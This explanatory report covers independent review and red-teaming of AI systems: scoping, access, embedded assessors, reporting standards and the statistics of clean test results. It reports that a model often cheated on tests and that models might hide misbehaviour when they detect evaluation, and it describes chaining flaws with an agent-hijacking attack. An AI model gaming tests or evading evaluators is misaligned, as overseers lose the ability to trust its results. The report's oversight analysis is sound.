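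Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo reported it complete. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

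### When a system learns from its own effects

A recommender system chooses what people see and then learns from how they respond. This feedback loop is performative prediction in a system that keeps retraining.

A feedback loop can make a feed more extreme even if the user's tastes never change. Suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of sad and cheerful videos, and a user finishes 60% of the sad ones and 50% of the cheerful ones. If each new feed matches the mix of videos the user finished in the last one, the ratio of sad to cheerful videos grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. After ten rounds, 86% of the feed is sad. The viewing history looks like that of someone with a strong taste for sad videos, although the user's completion rates haven't changed. A reviewer needs a record of every video the system showed, including those the user didn't finish, to tell these two kinds of user apart.

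Experiments on Twitter have measured part of a real feedback loop between the ranking algorithm and its users. The ranking led people to spend more time on the platform, which changed the kind of behaviour it learned from. Milli and colleagues found that readers felt angrier immediately after reading the algorithm's tweets than after reading chronological ones, by 0.27 standard deviations. Neither result shows how the changed behaviour altered later rankings.

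That later effect could be large. Milli and colleagues point out that authors may learn to write whatever the ranking promotes, and that users tend to follow accounts it shows them. Both would gradually change the chronological feed too, so comparing the two feeds could understate the ranking's total influence. But the immediate effects may fade. The researchers cite experiments by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on political polarisation over up to three months. Those experiments did not cover changes in what people write.

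A company could measure more of the loop by randomly splitting new users into two groups. One group's feed would keep learning from them, while the other's would stop after the first day. After two months, both groups would choose from the same set of videos. If the feeds had diverged but the choices had not, the loop would have changed what people saw but not their tastes. Different choices would suggest that it had changed their tastes too. The experiment would still miss effects on authors, because they write for both groups.

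### Why the cause is harder to establish

Failures in deployed systems are hard to trace to a single change because companies usually release many changes together, whereas a laboratory experiment can test one at a time. OpenAI said its April update included changes to user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Withdrawing the whole update showed that something in it was at fault, but not which part. Testing every combination of the three named changes would require eight versions of the model, including one with none of them.

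Accidents often have several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented the harm. In Tempe, Uber's software withheld hard braking for one second after recognising an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. By then it could no longer avoid the crash, so it did not brake hard. The test driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, that system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

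It would be wrong to attribute the death to the human-behaviour model alone, though a better model might have prevented it. The simulations are also limited because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

Every reconstruction of a failure depends on what the investigator holds constant. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, and she suffered minor injuries. The company says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

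That comparison assumes the human driver would also have approached at 17 mph. Braking with constant force over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here at least 17² − 6² = 253. On these figures, a car that approached at 15.9 mph or less and braked over the same distance would have stopped before reaching her. The regulator is examining whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, according to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*. Waymo's comparison doesn't answer that question, because it covers only how the car reacted once the child appeared.

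Individual crashes are also weak evidence of how often a system fails. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, which found that Waymo's cars had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. A system with a low overall crash rate can still have a serious fault near school buses, because encounters with them are a small part of all driving. To measure that fault, a reviewer would need to count the encounters as well as the violations.

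## How independent reviews have been organised

Companies usually have the logs, models and staff that could help explain a fault, so outsiders can rarely examine a system thoroughly without the developer's cooperation. Before a review starts, the two sides agree on what the reviewers may examine, how long they have and which threats they will test for. These terms limit what even a skilled team can find.

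### Scope and team

A review of the household robot could cover only the software that chooses its actions, or it could also cover the recordings used to train the robot, the company's updates and the carer who is supposed to read the alerts. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours the wider scope and warns against "abstraction errors", in which auditors examine one part and draw conclusions about the whole. Auditors who tested only the robot's forecasts might find them accurate without discovering that nobody reads the alerts.

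The scope should also name the expected uses and users. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and note that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. When a system models people, unexpected users can cause as much trouble as unexpected uses. For example, a robot that has learned the habits of one elderly resident may badly mispredict the behaviour of her five-year-old grandson.

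OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that company staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results, and outside experts then refine or extend the list. Ideally, each area comes with a hypothesis about who might cause what harm to whom. Starting with the company's own list risks leaving out an important area, as OpenAI's tests left out flattery before the GPT-4o update.

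The areas of testing determine who should be on the team. OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, and prioritised misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3. A team for the household robot would need an engineer to test its world model and a behavioural scientist to run experiments with people. Home carers know which falls and lapses are common, and residents can point out goals that the designers left off the list. Few organisations employ all these people, so *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors use subcontractors or form consortia.

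### Access to each component

Ahmad and colleagues compare four versions of a model that a company can give to red-teamers: one without safeguards, one with some of them, one with nearly all of them, and the released product. Testing the version without safeguards shows what the model can do on its own, but the findings may be out of date by the time of release. Red-teamers who test the released product see exactly what users encounter, but users already have access to it by then.

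All four are versions of the policy. None includes the reward model or the human comparisons used to train it, although Ahmad and colleagues accept that other kinds of assessment may need deeper access. The table lists what reviewers would need to run the tests in earlier sections.

| Component | Access needed | What it allows reviewers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The formula or training reward, the weight on each part, and a history of changes | Change one weight and see which actions change |
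| Preference model | The comparison data, the instructions to annotators, and the reward model's weights or unlimited use of its scores | Search for texts that the model overrates and check them with people |
| Goal set | The list of goals and the rule that produced it | Add, remove or split goals |
| Human-behaviour model | Behaviour logs that include the options people had, the user simulator and its instructions, and permission to recruit new users | Compare predictions with real people and substitute a rival model |
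| World model | Its rollouts (predicted sequences of events) for rejected plans as well as chosen ones, sensor logs, and an independent simulator | Compare predicted and actual outcomes |
| Policy | Saved versions from training, decision logs, and the ability to run the system with one part replaced | Trace a bad action to the part that caused it |

Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for safety risks, has proposed something similar for chatbots. In its "training-run assessments", reviewers would examine saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at training tasks, the tasks themselves, the reward signals, the example answers used in training, and how the developer reacted to warning signs. They would then have most of what the table lists for a chatbot's objective and policy.

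Developers have good reasons to protect some of this material, since behaviour logs contain personal data and a competitor could copy a reward model from its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary might be good enough for checking average behaviour, but it could easily leave out the rare case that a red team is looking for. More access also helps only if reviewers can use it well, as the auditing games showed.

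### Time and threat assumptions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from another non-profit investigated the break-in. They first had two days on site at OpenAI and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

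Apollo Research has since agreed to send six people to OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, they will spend about 500 person-days there, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigation.

Some faults take a long time to appear, however many people look for them. A program can search overnight for gibberish that a reward model scores highly, but to find out whether a robot gradually makes a resident less active, reviewers have to follow the resident for months or study homes where the robot has already been in use that long.

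The threat assumptions state what the adversary wants, knows and can change. For systems that model people, they should include cases with no malicious adversary. A resident may give the household robot a mistaken order, or the robot's planner may choose a plan that the world model scores too highly. If the team assumes an outside attacker, its testers may put a misleading sticker near a glass door but may not edit the training data. If the team assumes a dishonest data supplier, the testers may edit the data too. Reviewers should settle these limits before testing, or the developer can dismiss an awkward finding as unrealistic.

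### Testing, response and retest

OpenAI asks its red-teamers to record each finding in a set format, usually with the conversation, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reason for it. Staff can then turn the best findings into automated tests for later models.

Faults that look harmless on their own can be dangerous together. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When the testers combined them with an attack that hijacks an AI agent, they could take control of the computer session in about half of their attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The team included experts in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, and it had seen the product before release.

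The developer then decides what to do about the findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review for the release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Outside experts spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's experiments on how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. OpenAI published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others, so readers could judge its response. But the experts did not run their own experiments, so they could have missed an error that was not visible in the material they received.

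Reviewers often do not get to check whether a repair has worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards before the model's release. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external red-teaming confirmed this. In the summer of 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, reviewed the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches.

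A simple retest can take only a few attempts. If an attack worked half the time and the repair did nothing, the attack would have only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. Rare faults take longer to retest. For a mistake the robot used to make on 1% of mornings, reviewers would need about 300 mornings without it. They should also try variations, because the developer may have blocked only the exact case in the report.

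A repaired system can soon change again. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should apply only to the version, users and setting that the reviewers tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. It recommends occasional deep reviews, extra ones after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. A robot that retrains every week on its resident's behaviour would need a rule for how much it may change before someone must retest it.

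### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The proposal describes level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends it for all of the most capable models. It recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors need more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

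For the household robot, a level 1 auditor might test the robot and read the company's summary of its accidents. A level 2 auditor might also sample the full accident records and ask staff how they decide whether to release an update. A level 4 auditor would have to be sure that no second set of accident records existed.

### Tests between rival companies

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI checked, among other things, whether Anthropic's models put developers' rules ahead of conflicting requests from users, made up facts, or schemed, and how easily users could get round the models' safeguards.

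A rival has the skills to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But each company knew that the other was also testing its models and would publish the results, which could encourage both to be lenient. The exchange also came too late to influence the decision to release the models. Testing only public models protected the companies' secrets, but it gave neither company access to the other's reward models or preference data. If both companies had overlooked the same kind of fault, the exchange would probably have missed it too.

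### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside reviewer who works inside an AI developer with some internal access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring such assessors into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Six days after Amodei's promise, Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models during training, follow the company's decisions and speak directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report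 it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic also plans to work with other evaluators, and Accenture with other developers.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the research labs Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms in the table come from Mother Jones and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi.

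| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months. OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run. The scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
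| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with eight more planned for early 2027. OpenAI approves the models, documents and staff in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal states of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some |

OpenAI describes the access it gives assessors as deep. Depending on the assessment, this access includes saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company hopes assessors will find failures it did not anticipate.

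Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessments are very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

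The limit on conversations matters because a few employees may know about an undocumented problem. If five people in a group of 100 know about it, interviewing ten members at random gives a 42% chance of reaching at least one of them. If the company chooses the ten, the chance could be zero. Letting assessors request additional people helps only if they know whom to ask for.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also accused it of retreating from the promise. One of them had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI apparently dismissed them for improperly sharing information with an outside safety project, according to thezvi, who worries that the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors. Even if the researchers hold a grudge, the published terms support their central complaint, since regular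 employees can use Slack and talk to one another without approval.

The agreements still give outside evaluators more access than earlier tests did. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the models' written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR will now be able to examine the training run. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though thezvi considers checking this the main job of an embedded evaluator. The agreements therefore provide some of the confidential information that level 2 assurance requires, but not the view of the whole company that it also requires.

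### Who pays, who chooses the questions and who may publish

The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from a shared fund or from governments. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. Separating payment from results removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason not to upset the client.

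*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. It also proposes standard contract terms to make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Apollo Research already excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company.

In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter proposing minimum conditions for evaluators. Under these conditions, evaluators would not belong to AI companies, do other significant business with them, or take any reward that depends on what the evaluation finds. Accenture's main business is helping organisations to use AI, so it would fail the second condition if it earned significant fees from deploying Anthropic's models. According to a news report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire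 for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but if OpenAI showed interest again, Goodfire would have a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

The evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and would use its own funds for any work with Anthropic. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

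An evaluator also needs control over both the questions and the means to answer them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish control over a test's design from control over the resources it needs, such as computers, models, data and funding. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the records do not show it running any models. In these cases, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources had partial independence at most.

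The sample is small, and none of these projects red-teamed a model of human behaviour, but the distinction applies to that work too. Reviewers might write excellent tests for the household robot's model of human behaviour and still depend on the company to run them and send back the results. They could not follow up a strange result right away, or be certain that they had received the results of every run.

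Assessors' right to publish is often limited too. OpenAI's standard terms require its written approval before an assessor publishes, and METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. Assessors can still refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that the organisation examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and declined to provide a formal assessment.

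### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, although that is beginning to change. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the new American laws. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most capable models to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state officially recognise organisations as independent verifiers if they show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require developers to use them. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A July 2026 bill in Congress would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months.

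The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, also calls for qualified independent evaluators. The code makes exceptions for models that are as safe as one already assessed and for companies that cannot find a suitable evaluator.

Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). OpenAI says its four agreements support these commitments. The accord is voluntary, so it gives no regulator the power to punish a company that ends its assessments or narrows their scope.

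The American laws also focus on the largest developers and on catastrophes. The Illinois audit would probably not cover a household robot that overestimates its residents' eyesight, even if it caused thousands of falls. Kalkar and colleagues want independent verification to cover everyday harms and the settings in which people use a system. In their view, the same model might need an independent review when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

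### What published reviews have examined

The next table shows which components outside reviewers examined directly. For comparison, it also includes the study of Twitter's ranking and the official investigation of Uber's fatal crash, though neither was a red-teaming exercise.

| Review | Objective or preference model | Human-behaviour model | World model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's external red teams, 2022–24 | No | No | No | Yes |
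| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes, with the software around it |
| Outside experts on gpt-oss, 2025 | No | No | No | Only through OpenAI's experiments |
| Apollo Research on GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes, for deception and sabotage |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes, with its written reasoning |
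| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 2026 | No | No | No | No, only the monitoring of agents |
| Milli and colleagues on Twitter, 2023 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| US National Transportation Safety Board on Uber, after the 2018 crash | No | Yes | In part | Yes |

Chatbots have no separate human-behaviour model or world model, which explains some of the gaps. But they do have reward models, and none of the chatbot reviews in the table tested one directly. Apollo Research's new assessment may come closer to doing so, because it will test the claim that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. The only two reviews in the table that examined a system's assumptions about people began without an invitation from the developer. Milli and colleagues recruited Twitter users themselves, and the safety board had legal powers to investigate a death.

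Nobody appears to have published an independent red-teaming of a complete assistance-game agent, or of a robot designed to preserve human power. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their Minecraft assistant themselves, and Heitzig and Potham did the same with their simulated robot. Yet these systems would be among the easiest to review, because their parts are explicit, and the existing versions are small and contain no customers' data. An outside team with the code could replace the human-behaviour model, change the goal set and recruit its own players without access to a company's offices.

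## How findings are reported and how far they can be trusted

Most readers of a published review cannot repeat it because they lack the reviewers' access to the system. They have to judge the review by what the reviewers disclose, which is often too little.

### What studies of practice have found

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared 104 research papers and six publicly described red-teaming exercises. The exercises covered GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models tested at a public event during the security conference DEF CON. Every exercise found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. The organisers published examples of that behaviour for only three exercises, and a full set of 38,961 attacks for one. No organiser gave the total cost.

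The time spent on testing also varied widely. Two of the models went through six or seven months of testing before release, while crowdworkers and members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The survey covers only what organisers chose to disclose, and it predates the outside reviews of 2025 and 2026.

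Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) and observed three public events: the DEF CON event, a test of chatbots' answers about elections, and a community event in Tulsa, Oklahoma. They found interviewees through their own networks and referrals from earlier interviewees, so the interviews show a range of opinions but not how common each one is.

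Interviewees disagreed about how much to tell testers. Open instructions allow testers to look for harms that nobody has thought of, while a list makes it more likely that they will cover the known ones. The organisers at DEF CON gave participants 21 categories of harm. One interviewee warned that people with a list tend to rely on it even when they are free to test for other harms.

Three of the researchers behind the 2024 survey later studied the effect of instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 exercises by people and 190 automated methods, and found thirteen ways instructions differ, including their length and whether they define harm. They then had a language model rewrite five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail,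 which produced 45 versions. The same model turned each version into 100 attacks and tried them on five target models, and another model judged whether they had succeeded. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / with a specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
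| Without / with worked examples of attacks | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with an explicit definition of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

Some differences were larger than these averages show. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and about 5% when they were more specific, probably because explicit requests triggered more refusals.

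The kind of harm affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of target model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. If the success rate started at 17%, the first change would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

The evidence is strongest for the effects of the kind of harm and the level of detail, because the researchers varied these deliberately. Worked examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so their apparent effects could be due to other differences between those texts. Because programs did all the attacking, the study can't show how strongly instructions affect human testers, who may ignore them or interpret them in their own way.

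### Reassurance without proof

In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues warned that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. A company can truthfully announce that it has red-teamed a model without saying what the testers looked for, what they found or what it fixed. Some practitioners interviewed by Singh and colleagues had the same worry, and one called the exercise more or less a waste of time if developers have no process for acting on the results.

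In all six exercises in the survey, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is a good reason to keep red-teaming, although it does not show that the models were safe once the testers had finished.

Another reply is that critics misunderstand the purpose of red-teaming. "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe", one interviewee told Singh and colleagues. In this view, a red team identifies a problem, and a separate measurement phase establishes how common it is and whether the system is safe. This is a fair defence of red-teaming, but not of a company that cites it as proof of safety. The same interviewee admitted that what counts as measurement is still "completely up for grabs", so a company could finish red-teaming without ever properly starting the measurement phase.

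Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may also do more in private than they disclose. But outsiders can't credit work they can't check, so companies can best answer the charge of security theatre by publishing more informative reports.

### What a useful report contains

The 2024 survey recommends that every report include at least the resources used, the results measured against goals set beforehand, the fixes that followed and any other evaluations of the same system. A review of a system that models people needs more detail, starting with which component and version were tested. If a robot retrains every week, its software version alone doesn't identify it, so reviewers should also record its settings and when it was last trained.

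Readers need to know the reviewers' access and methods to interpret their findings. A finding of "no fault in the world model" means little if the reviewers could only watch the kitchen robot from a distance. The methods include the instructions given to testers. If the exact wording could help attackers, Feffer and colleagues (2026) suggest describing the instructions using the thirteen features instead. The report should also give the number of people, hours and trials, including unsuccessful ones, because three months of testing without failures is much stronger evidence than an afternoon.

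For each failure, reviewers should describe the starting situation, the steps, the number of attempts and what the system should have done. If the failure depends on a person's behaviour, the steps have to include what that person knew, wanted and did. For example, if a robot fails only when someone confuses two orders, an engineer who always gives clear orders will never reproduce the failure.

The report should also state who decided that something was a failure, and how far they agreed. Of the 104 papers in the 2024 survey, 69 covered only harms that people may define differently, such as hate speech. Such disagreement is common in tests of preference models. If three out of ten residents like having their cupboards rearranged, the developer needs to know that, and a report that simply calls the rearranging a failure leaves it out.

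Severity is separate from frequency. A robot that gives someone the wrong medicine once a year may need more urgent repair than one that spills tea once a week. Small harms can also add up across many people, for instance if thousands of residents gradually walk less because a robot fetches everything for them. A single severity score could hide the difference between these cases, so reviewers should give their reasons for the score.

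Reviewers should list what they knowingly left untested. Without that list, readers may assume that a component missing from the findings passed its tests. According to the 2026 study, an exercise also cannot certify the absence of harms that nobody asked the testers to look for.

The report should record whether the developer accepts each finding, who will repair it and how someone will check the repair. The 2024 survey found that developers had mostly responded quietly, if at all, to published attacks. In one exception, OpenAI made ChatGPT less likely to reveal its training data, but only after the researchers had published their paper, 90 days after they first told the company. The repair may also belong outside the faulty component, and one of Singh and colleagues' interviewees said that the solution is often to change the software around a model. For example, a robot's developers could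 make it ask for confirmation before any irreversible action, whatever its human-behaviour model predicts.

### Reports of single flaws

Someone who finds a flaw outside an organised review also needs a place to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports, and the forms across all 12 range from 7 to 53 fields. People reporting flaws want short forms, while recipients want enough detail to reproduce the problem. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, since laws differ between places. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

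FLARE-AI is an open-source form that tries to satisfy both groups. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the material, because even possessing it can be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, but a full report can have up to 30. The person can download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. Sending it to several developers matters when their models share a flaw, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors.

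The question about bad intent is useful for systems that model people, because many of their faults involve no attacker. Under FLARE-AI's definitions, a robot that underestimates human error is a hazard, and if it hurts someone, that event is an incident. Four of the 12 existing reporting systems accept only vulnerabilities, which mostly means security threats, so their forms might not fit such a fault. Longpre and colleagues improved their form by having security researchers report real flaws with it, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

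### Who approves the text

The contract between reviewer and developer also affects what readers learn. Singh and colleagues distinguish full disclosure, selective disclosure with the system owner's approval, and no disclosure. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was selective disclosure, since it needed OpenAI's approval. METR also worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement.

METR defends these terms, arguing that companies should be able to share technical details with evaluators without making them public. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the text only for confidential information. METR reports that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone because of the check, and that it may freely publish anything based only on information that is now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.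 METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI's right to approve METR's report gives readers little reason to doubt the criticisms that METR published, such as its finding that the model often cheated on tests. The absence of a criticism is weaker evidence that the model lacks a problem, because readers cannot rule out that the approval terms kept the criticism out. A contract could reduce this uncertainty by listing the kinds of facts the developer may remove, setting a deadline for its objections and requiring a visible note wherever it removes something.

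### What finding nothing can show

Suppose a robot fails in a proportion p of all trials. The probability that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%, which is roughly the upper limit at 95% confidence. A robot with that rate would pass all 300 trials about 4.9% of the time. The limit is about 10% after 30 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000. With one failure in 300 trials, it is about 1.6%. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high for a widely used product. If 10,000 households each gave their robot ten orders a day, there would be about 1,000 failures a day.

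The calculation depends on the trials being independent. Suppose 30 residents each give ten orders, and the robot fails only with people whose accent it mishears. Ten orders from the same person then provide no more information than one, so the reviewers have 30 useful trials rather than 300, and the fault could still affect nearly 10% of residents.

The trials must also be a random sample of the situations the result is supposed to cover. Red-teamers deliberately break this rule, because they choose each trial based on earlier ones. If they spend 300 trials putting stickers near a glass door, they learn almost nothing about wet floors. Even when a thorough search of this kind finds no failures, the formula can't be used to estimate a failure rate, so reviewers can only report what they tried and for how long.

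Repairs can also make the limit misleading. Suppose 300 random trials produce six failures. The developer blocks only those six cases, and the system passes when the team runs the same 300 trials again. The 3/n formula now gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, but the rate in new situations is still about 2%. Selective publication has a similar effect. If a developer tests 20 versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass 300 trials, and the developer could publish only that result.

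Differences between testers and users can matter just as much. Suppose a robot fails only when someone gives it a mistaken order, and experienced testers make a mistake in 1% of their orders. Their 300 trials then include about three mistaken orders. Even if the robot handles all three without failing, its failure rate on such orders could be as high as 63%. If residents make mistakes in 10% of their orders, up to 6.3% of all their orders could end in failure, although the formula gave a limit of 1%.

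A capable AI system may also pass a red-team test because it has learned to avoid detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it might become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. More trials of the same kind would not distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only when it detects a test.

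For most systems, reviewers can avoid the statistical problems by working in two stages. They first search freely for faults. Once those faults are repaired, they stop changing the system and test it on new situations drawn at random from real use, with people who resemble its users. The first stage produces a list of faults and the second an estimated failure rate, which the report should present separately.

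### Comparing success rates

Red teams often report the share of their attacks that succeeded, but they calculate it in different ways, so ranking systems by this figure can mislead. One team might count every attempt separately, while another counts a request as a success if any of ten attempts works. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the first team will report about 5% and the second about 40% for the same system.

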